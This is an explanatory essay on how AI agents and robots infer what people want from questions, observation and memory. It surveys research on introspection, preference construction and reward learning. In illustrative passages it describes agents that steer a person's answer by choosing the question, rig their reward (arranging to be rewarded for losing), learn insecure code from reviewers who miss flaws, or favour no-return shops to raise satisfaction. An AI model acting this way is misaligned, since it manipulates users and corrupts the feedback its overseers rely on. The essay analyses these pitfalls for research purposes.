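An agent that can ask only a few questions has to consider what else it could ask. If Ana will put up with only one question, the robot should ask about the jug and guess the radio station. Asking about the radio would use up its one chance to ask about the jug, even if the radio question takes her no effort to answer.

People may also ignore a question that looks like too much work. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore includes the chance of getting a reply in the expected information gain. Suppose a detailed question would bring 2 bits if answered, but only 40% of people would answer it. If the agent learns nothing from silence, the expected gain is 0.8 bits. If 95% would answer a simpler question that brings 1 bit, its expected gain is 0.95 bits, so it's the better choice.

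Acting too soon can also use up a user's patience. In Drift-Bench++, each user starts with limited patience, and turning down a bad proposal uses more of it than answering a question. Once it runs out, the agent must go ahead with what it knows. An agent that guesses to spare the user a question may therefore annoy them more.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents have to ration their questions, testing eight models on customer service tasks with simulated users. With no limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per session. The study counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was avoidable. When annotators judged which of two conversations with equal numbers of questions took more effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time.

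Limiting the agents to one to three questions reduced the demand on the person's attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward. They would have earned some of that reward without asking anything, so the limits removed a larger share of the benefit of asking than the 6% to 14% drop in reward suggests. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained. GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 got more than twice as much reward from each unit of attention as any of the other models.

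An agent can avoid asking a question if the user has already answered it or the agent can look up the answer. One agent, for example, asked a customer which order they meant when the customer had only one. A better question was whether the customer would accept a particular replacement, since only the customer could decide that. When the researchers had agents check each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers, the attention cost fell by another 13% with little loss of reward. The same check without the memory lowered the reward. The memory kept the user's words separate from what the agent had found with its tools, so that the agent wouldn't infer that the customer wanted a larger size just because it was in stock.

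## What people cannot say, will not say, or decide only when asked

An agent that asks customers whether they would accept a replacement assumes that they already have a view and will report it. The robot in Ana's kitchen made the same assumption. It allowed for 5% of answers being wrong but treated the errors as random, when many follow a pattern. People misjudge why they chose something or how much they will enjoy it, and sometimes they have a reason not to be fully truthful. They may be judging an action the agent never took. They may also have no preference until they hear the question, in which case the agent can influence the answer by what it asks.

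### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

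People seem to answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have influenced them. In another of the studies, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had made the extract more moving. Students whose version left it out predicted much the same, so the readers' reports about themselves were about as informative as an outsider's guess.

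Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tested whether shoppers knew the causes of their decision, not whether they were aware of the decision process. A shopper could know exactly how she compared the stockings without knowing that their order had affected her.

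People may not remember which option they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% by the most generous count. They explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as choices they had, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. An assistant that ordered the wrong jacket and asked the user what they liked about it might get a fluent but useless answer. But the choice of photograph had no lasting effect on the participants, and people might well pay more attention to a jacket.

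The best evidence that people can accurately report how they make choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained each person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Specialists in decision-making had predicted 0.44 for homes.

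Morris and colleagues also paid other people to infer the weights from a participant's choices. These observers reached average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so asking people worked better than having someone else watch them. However, the researchers measured accuracy against a model fitted to the choices, so the study can't show that asking would beat a program that analysed all 100 choices.

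The two sides were asking about different things. Someone's account of what mattered is good evidence if they weighed rent against size with both figures on the screen. But if they were influenced by something they would consider irrelevant, their account mostly reflects their theory of what ought to matter. An agent looking for a flat for Ana should believe her when she says quiet matters more to her than a big kitchen, but be more sceptical if she says the order of the listings made no difference.

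### Predicting how it will feel

People can know what they want and still be wrong about how it will feel to have it. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that people are good at predicting whether something will be pleasant, but usually overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long. University students expected their dormitory assignment to make a large difference to their happiness a year later, but students in desirable and undesirable dormitories turned out to be almost equally happy. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people make this mistake because they picture the event, forget everything else that will occupy them, and don't foresee how quickly they will get used to it.

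Some of the error may come from the questionnaires. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports an argument by Levine and colleagues that people can predict how they will feel about an event, but seem worse at it in studies that ask how they will feel in general. *Using emotion to guide decisions* also cites evidence that people predict their feelings about the event itself more accurately. An agent should therefore ask Ana how she would feel about a balcony, not how happy she would be in general if she had one.

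Everyday forecasts are also less extreme. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day. On a scale from 0 to 100, they overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points. Their forecasts tended to be right about whether a day would be better or worse than usual, but they overstated the difference. When someone predicted a day ten points better than their usual, it turned out about three points better on average.

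Often an agent only needs to know which option would make a person happier. If two flats cost the same and Ana expects to be happier in the one with the balcony, the agent can choose that one. If the balcony costs an extra 200 a month, the agent also needs to know how much happier she would be, and people tend to exaggerate that.

### Answers with a purpose

Someone may know the true answer but give a different one to influence what the agent does. Suppose a robot sets the heating to the average of what Ana and her brother request. She wants 21 degrees and he wants 19, so honest answers give 20. If she asks for 23 while he still asks for 19, she gets 21. He can exaggerate too, by asking for 17, and soon the robot can't infer much about what they want from either request.

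The robot can remove this incentive by changing how it uses the answers. If Ana's sister also lives there and wants 20 degrees, the robot could choose the middle request of the three. Ana can't raise the temperature by saying 23 instead of 21, because the middle request would still be 20. This works as long as each person prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal.

People also answer to look good. Suppose Ana has guests, and the robot offers her a third biscuit. If she doesn't want it, she always says no. If she does want it, she still says no 60% of the time because the guests are listening. If the robot starts from even odds, the probability that she wants the biscuit after she says no is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or about 0.38. If she says yes, she certainly wants it. An answer that undercuts the impression someone wants to give is therefore stronger evidence than one that supports it, and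 asking Ana in private would make her "no" more informative.

It is often hard to tell a sincere answer from one meant to make a good impression. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment in which people chose between better air quality and a better computer, and said how much money each improvement was worth to them. In 41% of cases, they chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. They may have wanted to seem public-spirited. Slovic suggests that having to choose makes people look for good reasons, and that there are nobler reasons for clean air than for a faster computer. If he is right, the method of asking helped determine what people preferred, and they were not hiding their real preference.

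### Praise for the wrong thing

An honest answer can also mislead an agent if the person has a false belief about what the agent did. In one case, an AI system was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The human judges saw only a video, and sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the system should treat such approval as a response to what the judge believed had happened. If the judge thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval is evidence that people want it to hold the ball.

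They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball, and assume that a person's feedback adds up like this:

feedback = sum over features of (how much of the feature the person believes there was) × (how much they value it)

The true value of the behaviour has the same form, with the actual amount of each feature in place of the believed amount.

Suppose Ana's robot wipes her fern's leaves with a damp cloth but doesn't water the fern. Ana sees drops on the leaves and gives the robot 5 points. If she thinks the robot watered the fern, the points are for watering. If she saw it with the cloth, they are for clean leaves. A robot that credits the points to what it did will keep wiping the leaves in both cases, and in the first case the fern will die for lack of water.

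Even when the agent knows what someone believes, that person's feedback may fit several reward functions. If Ana always thinks the robot has watered the fern and swept the floor, and always gives 5 points, she may value watering at 5 and sweeping at 0, or watering at 1 and sweeping at 4. If one day she thinks it has only swept, and gives 1 point, then she values sweeping at 1 and watering at 4.

Lang and Forré give a more worrying example, in which someone reviews code and never notices a security hole. Their feedback is consistent with any value they might place on security holes, including a positive one, so a system could learn to write insecure code without contradicting any of the reviews. Adding one piece of code where the reviewer does notice a hole fixes this, even if they still miss the hole in another. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the examples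 vary enough to separate the features.

This requires a correct list of the features someone cares about and a model of what they believed each time. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has these for a real person. They suggest building a more flexible model from the internal concepts of a large AI system, hoping that it would include the person's own concepts and beliefs. But a model that allows for more possibilities leaves at least as much ambiguity. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well a system could estimate anyone's beliefs in practice. A simpler remedy is for Ana's robot to ask what she thinks it did before asking how she liked it.

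### Preferences that form during the question

Sometimes there is no earlier preference to report. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chips if won | Chips if lost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12 | +12 | −24 | +9 |
| Riskier | 2 in 12 | +79 | −5 | +9 |

Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

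The gamblers don't seem to have been indifferent between the bets, although both are worth 9 chips on average. If they had been, their prices should have favoured each bet about equally, but the prices strongly favoured the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. In a later study, the share of such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a film pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to use as a starting point for a price.

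The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They gave people better incentives and tested whether people were inflating their prices as a bargaining tactic, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to give consistent answers, but this doesn't show which of their two original answers was right.

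The effect can matter for much more than a few casino chips. In another study that Slovic describes, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. An agent would therefore fund a different programme depending on which question it asked.

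Slovic limits the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment. Ana doesn't construct a preference for tea each morning, but she might well construct one if the robot asked how much she would pay for a quieter street. Ram and colleagues would class the amount as a detail she has yet to settle. Slovic and two colleagues compared people who design such questions to architects rather than to archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

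### Choosing the question that pays

When a person decides only when asked, an agent with a stake in the answer has an incentive to choose the question that makes its preferred answer more likely. Suppose Ana hasn't decided between having tea and getting her plants watered. The robot makes good tea, worth 10 points if that is what she wants, but it spills when it waters, so watering is worth only 4. If it asks "Shall I put the kettle on?", she settles on tea 80% of the time. If it asks "Shall I see to the plants?", she settles on plants 80% of the time. The robot scores an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4, or 8.8 points, by asking about the kettle, and 5.2 by asking about the plants. A robot that maximises its score will therefore ask about the kettle, steering her towards tea without lying.

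The simulated users in Drift-Bench++ can also change their minds during a conversation, so this kind of influence is possible even when an agent asks in good faith. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions for distinguishing it from honest learning. They apply to any learning process, meaning any rule that turns the full record of an agent's actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions.

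A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change the average, weighted by probability, of the reward functions it might end up with. The robot's process is riggable because the chance that it ends up serving tea is 80% with one question and 20% with the other.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only reveal facts that were already settled:

P(reward function | record) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward function | world) × P(world | record)

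The first factor on the right does not depend on the agent's actions, so the agent can learn which world it is in but cannot affect which reward function is correct in that world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Being a banker is easier and gives 10 points of reward, while being a doctor gives 1. Whether the process is safe depends on what the child believes the parents would say.

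| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, equally likely on either career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that they disagree, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. When the answers are independent, the child can't favour either career in advance. But the parents might still disagree, and then asking the mother would make "banker" certainly correct and asking the father would make "doctor" certainly correct. No fact about the world could make both true, so the child's choice of parent must affect the result.

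An influenceable process can cause trouble even if nobody can rig it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

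Riggable processes lead to stranger behaviour. In a small simulation of the same example, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, and Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it still went to ask her, because only hearing the answer would change its reward function. It scored 9.5 but could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking. Until it asked, it treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, although it had earned −0.1 by the correct reward function.

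### Asking what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal we will have written in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. But if we tell it to pursue the goal we would have written had we never turned it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In the simulation, an agent given this kind of target went straight for the correct career when it knew what the mother would say.

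The remedy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must get a great deal right in advance. They would also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Constructed preferences add another difficulty. Ana's robot could aim for the answer she would have given to a standard question, but someone has to choose the question. Asking which road safety programme she prefers and asking for the missing figure could give opposite targets, even though the robot could influence neither.

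A fixed target also doesn't account for good reasons to change one's mind. If the robot offers Ana a tea she has never tried and she loves it, her new preference depends on what the robot did, but she would still want the robot to respect it. The formal conditions don't distinguish this case from manipulation.

Asking Ana afterwards may not help, because people can lose track of how their views have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely to write them tended to move towards the view in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. If a robot had changed Ana's mind like this, she could honestly tell it that she had always felt that way.

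Satisfaction is no safer as a target. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with choices they can't reverse, because they work harder to see the good in them. A shopping assistant rewarded for satisfied customers might therefore learn to prefer shops that don't accept returns. Its customers might really be happier with their purchases, but most people would want a say in whether the assistant chooses shops this way.

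### Watching has the same problem

Watching what people choose is not necessarily safer than relying on what they say. Choice is one of the methods that Slovic compares, and it gives one of the conflicting answers. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right were also choosing in front of an observer. Suppose Ana likes Assam and Darjeeling equally, but takes whichever tin is on the right four times out of five. If the robot puts the Darjeeling on the right and applies the noisily rational model with β at 1, it will conclude that she values Darjeeling 1.4 points more, although the difference came from how the robot arranged the shelf.

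The conditions for a safe learning process apply equally to answers and actions, since both are observations in the agent's record. A robot with a stake in the outcome can rig what it sees by moving a tin, just as it can rig what it hears by rewording a question. It may also control what Ana sees, as in the work on interference by Emmons and colleagues. People can also change their behavior when they know they are being watched, and Ana may skip the third biscuit if she thinks the robot is counting.

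Watching is safer if the observer can't affect the person. A camera that nobody knows about can't steer anyone's choices, though it raises obvious objections. The agent also can't influence evidence from before it arrived. When a robot first enters a room and finds a vase intact, it had no part in keeping the vase that way. After the robot has tidied the room for a month, the room's condition reflects the robot's habits as well as Ana's.

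## Using what is seen, remembered and said together

A robot that has seen Ana take the jug, remembers her Sundays and hears her say "tea" can combine this evidence by multiplying odds. In the kitchen example, the robot already had the likelihoods it needed. A real robot also has to work out how likely Ana would be, given a particular goal, to push its arm aside, say "not there" or switch it off.

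### Treating everything as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* uses one formula for all such evidence. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that she tends to pick options that lead to behaviour she values:

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward of the option) over all the options

This is the noisily rational model with its denominator written out. To use it, the agent needs to know what the options were. It also needs a rule that turns each option into behaviour it can score, because a sentence or a push has no reward of its own.

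| What Ana does | What she could have done instead | Behaviour the robot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Take any other route | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it differently, or not at all | The whole movement, bent to pass through the new position |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | Any route that stays off the rug |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping there, compared with carrying on |

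Considering what else a person could have said keeps the robot from taking her too literally. If she tells it not to go into the water, it could obey by never moving again. But if she wanted it to stay put, she would probably have told it to, so her instruction is evidence that she wants it to go somewhere.

The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be evidence. If Ana hits the off switch when she could have said "a bit to the left", the robot was probably doing something that a small correction wouldn't fix. A robot can also use the formula to decide what kind of feedback to request. In the paper's experiments, when the robot knew little about what the person wanted, it learned the most from demonstrations. Later, it learned more from asking the person to compare two possible behaviours.

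### The empty tin

The same choice can be strong evidence of what a person wants or almost none, depending on the options they had. Suppose Ana has to pick one of two routes to a door, one across a rug and one around it. Going around is evidence that she wants to spare the rug, but not that she wants to reach the door, since both routes end there. If she could have walked anywhere, the same path would be evidence of both.

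A mistake about the options can therefore cause a mistake about what someone wants. Suppose a robot thinks Ana is equally likely to prefer Assam or Darjeeling. Her favourite is worth 3 points to her, the other tea 1 and no tea 0. β is 1. She drinks Assam every morning.

| Ana's options | Probability that she prefers Assam, after one morning | After five mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Assam or Darjeeling | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
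| Assam or no tea | 0.57 | 0.79 |

If the Darjeeling tin has been empty all week and the robot doesn't know, it will be almost certain by Friday that she prefers Assam, when it should still have serious doubts. Watching her for longer makes this worse, because the robot misreads every breakfast in the same way.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classify the ways a robot can be wrong about a person's options and find that the consequences differ by kind of error. Some kinds neither help nor harm on average. If Ana's kitchen has a tin of chicory that she would never touch, whichever tea she prefers, not knowing about it is harmless, because the robot will draw the same conclusions as one that does know.

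### Joining words to actions

To combine several pieces of evidence, the robot multiplies their likelihoods:

P(all the evidence | reward function) = P(what she did | reward function) × P(what she said | reward function) × ...

This is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed. They often aren't, because people choose their words to fit what they are doing. Someone who says "Can you hold that door?" usually means the door they are walking towards.

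In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) deal with this by having the assistant infer the person's plan as well as her goal. They assume that she works out a plan for both of them, follows it herself and mentions a few of its steps aloud. Her actions and her words are separate evidence about the same plan. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words under each possible plan.

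In one household task, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the plates are good evidence that she wants three of each.

Because the plan covers both the person and the assistant, an assistant that has stood still so far could wrongly take its own inaction as a sign that the plan doesn't require its help. The researchers avoid this by having it count only the person's actions as evidence.

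They tested the assistant on 30 puzzles, in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems with six to twelve possible goals. They also tested versions with one source removed. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
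| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the gem puzzles, guessing at random would give 0.25, so the actions were nearly useless by themselves. But adding them to the instructions raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.74. A few steps to the left can show which of three red keys a person means by "the red key", even when they don't show which gem she is after. A group of 100 people who saw the same puzzles averaged 0.67.

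Using instructions and actions together also made the assistant more useful. With instructions alone, it took 26% longer to get the person to her gem, and with actions alone, 68% longer. Some of the best help didn't require knowing the goal. When someone asked for a red door and there were two, the assistant opened the one that led to both likely gems.

The researchers varied how much the actions and the instructions revealed, and deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous. Watching the person would have added less if the requests had been clearer. The assistant also couldn't ask which key the person meant, as most people would.

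### Adding questions

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking robot that can ask the person questions. Its method, BALI, doesn't need a list of possible dishes. The person says something like "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts cooking. After each step, a language model proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions, and the robot looks a few moves ahead for a step that would help with the likely dishes. It asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after it has asked a question.

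The researchers ran 967 simulations, with recipes that took about 23 steps on average. These are the results when the robot had no list of dishes and used a small language model:

| Evidence | Wasted steps per dish | Top guess right | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| Words only | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| Both | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Both, with questions | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |

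Combining words and actions more than halved the robot's wasted steps but hardly improved its top guess. This is possible because similar dishes share many steps, so a robot that doesn't know whether the person wants red or white sauce can still fetch the pasta. By contrast, asking roughly two questions per dish made the top guess right far more often but reduced wasted steps by only 0.8.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each source, because the words-only robot used an earlier method that doesn't plan ahead. Better planning probably accounts for some of BALI's lead. Knowing the possible dishes also mattered a great deal. When the researchers gave BALI all 30 recipes and many ways of making each, it wasted 0.12 steps per dish without asking questions and none when it asked them.

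The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. In one of three trials with real people, the robot started blending a smoothie before it had fetched all the ingredients. It also took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step, which would frustrate someone who is cooking.

### Several days of history

BALI starts each meal with no memory of the previous one. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that helps simulated people around the house for several days and remembers what happened. Every hour from morning to evening, the robot sees the person begin an activity and has to work out what help they need with the rest of it. It can first ask what the person is trying to do, what specific help they need, or both.

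Robots that could ask questions generally inferred people's needs better than robots that had to guess. The difference was clearer in the harder version of the task, where the robot saw a video of the person's first action without a description. The robot's inferences also got worse when the history and its model of the person were removed, and when it inferred the specific task without first inferring the person's overall intention. He et al. plot these comparisons day by day but don't give a single figure for how much each source added.

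The best versions learned from experience when to ask. They often asked a lot at the beginning and less as the history grew. When the person or the home changed from day to day, history was less dependable and asking was especially useful. But asking more wasn't always better. The version that asked the most was good at identifying specific tasks but weaker at identifying people's overall goals.

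To measure whether the questions were worthwhile, the researchers divide the robot's accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60, while one that asks at every step scores 0.50 even with perfect accuracy. A robot that asks at one step in four needs 75% accuracy to match the 0.60 score. The penalty for a question is the same however serious the mistake it prevents.

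PACT probably overstates how much a real person's answer would help. When the robot asks, the simulated person reveals their true intention and the robot adopts it. Real people can't reveal their true intention if they are unsure what they want or misunderstand the question.

### Three helpers

Even if these systems do better with more sources, more access may not always be better. To test this, we can imagine three people who want to help Ana, each with one kind of access. A stranger can see into her kitchen through the window. A housemate of ten years is in the next room and has only his memory of her. A newcomer can't see her and has never met her, but has a questionnaire that she is willing to answer.

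On a routine Tuesday, the housemate does best. He knows Ana wants tea without milk. The stranger sees her pick up the jug and expects her to water the plants. The newcomer asks and learns that she wants tea, but brings it with milk, because the questionnaire didn't mention milk and it never occurred to Ana that anyone would add it.

The next morning, a doctor tells Ana to give up caffeine. The housemate confidently makes Ana's usual tea. The stranger sees Ana packing her tea tins into a box and realises something has changed, though Ana might be moving house. The newcomer does best by asking "What would you like to drink?" But if the questionnaire offers only Assam, Darjeeling or Earl Grey, Ana may tick one just to be polite.

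Then one evening she collapses and can't speak, so the questionnaire is now useless. The stranger sees her fall and calls an ambulance, which requires only the assumption that Ana, like nearly anybody, would want one. At the hospital, the housemate can tell the doctors that she is allergic to penicillin. If they ask whether she would want to be on a ventilator, he may predict her answer no better than the rule based on public opinion that Shalowitz and colleagues tested.

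An agent might infer Ana's goal more reliably by combining what it sees, what it remembers and what she says, since each is sometimes misleading. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time about whether she wants tea or is watering her plants, and all three indicate tea. If their errors are independent and the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the odds on tea are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

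But perhaps the newcomer got the questions from the housemate, and the stranger asked the housemate what Ana uses the jug for. If the housemate's idea of Ana is out of date, all three can be wrong together. In the extreme case where the other two always share his errors, their agreement is no stronger evidence than his opinion alone, which gives odds of 4 to 1. They would then be wrong one time in five while feeling 98% sure.

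Ana herself can be the shared cause, for example if she wrongly believes that ferns need very little water. The stranger sees her walk past the fern without watering it, the housemate remembers that she seldom waters it, and she tells the newcomer that a few drops are plenty. All three understand her correctly, so they let the fern die. More evidence about what Ana does and thinks won't reveal her mistake, but a book about ferns would.

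An AI system with a camera, a memory and a chat window can also make errors that share a cause, especially if one language model interprets all the input. In BALI, the robot uses a person's answer in its running summary, its list of likely dishes and its planning, so one misunderstood answer could distort all three.

An agent that suspects a shared cause can estimate it, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant does with the person's plan. Ana's helpers could consider that the housemate's knowledge might be out of date. Seeing the tea tins in a box would then make them trust his memory less, and also the questionnaire and the reading of the jug that came from it.

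### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave, and both expect the models to infer more than people say. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models that understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what someone intends and prefers.

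In an example from the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Under the Spec, the assistant should avoid this by considering which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec more than once, so the current wording may differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees the October 2026 revision as similar to the old version in philosophy and practice.

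In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith start from the request and want Claude to ask when its ambiguity is genuine. The desktop example shows why it also helps to start from the action, as OpenAI's 2025 advice does. "Clean up my desktop" may not seem ambiguous until the model considers deleting something. There can be genuine ambiguity about which radio station Ana wants, but picking the wrong one hardly matters. Applied mechanically, Anthropic's test would have the robot ask anyway, but the constitution relies so heavily on judgement that it is presumably not meant to be read that way.

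The value of asking a question depends on both the ambiguity and the stakes. Neither company asks its models to calculate this for every request, and the calculation would help only if the models had good probabilities. The models have to learn from examples instead, and Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. It would be difficult, for example, if an assistant remembered that Ana always drinks Assam and she asked for "the usual" an hour after seeing her doctor.
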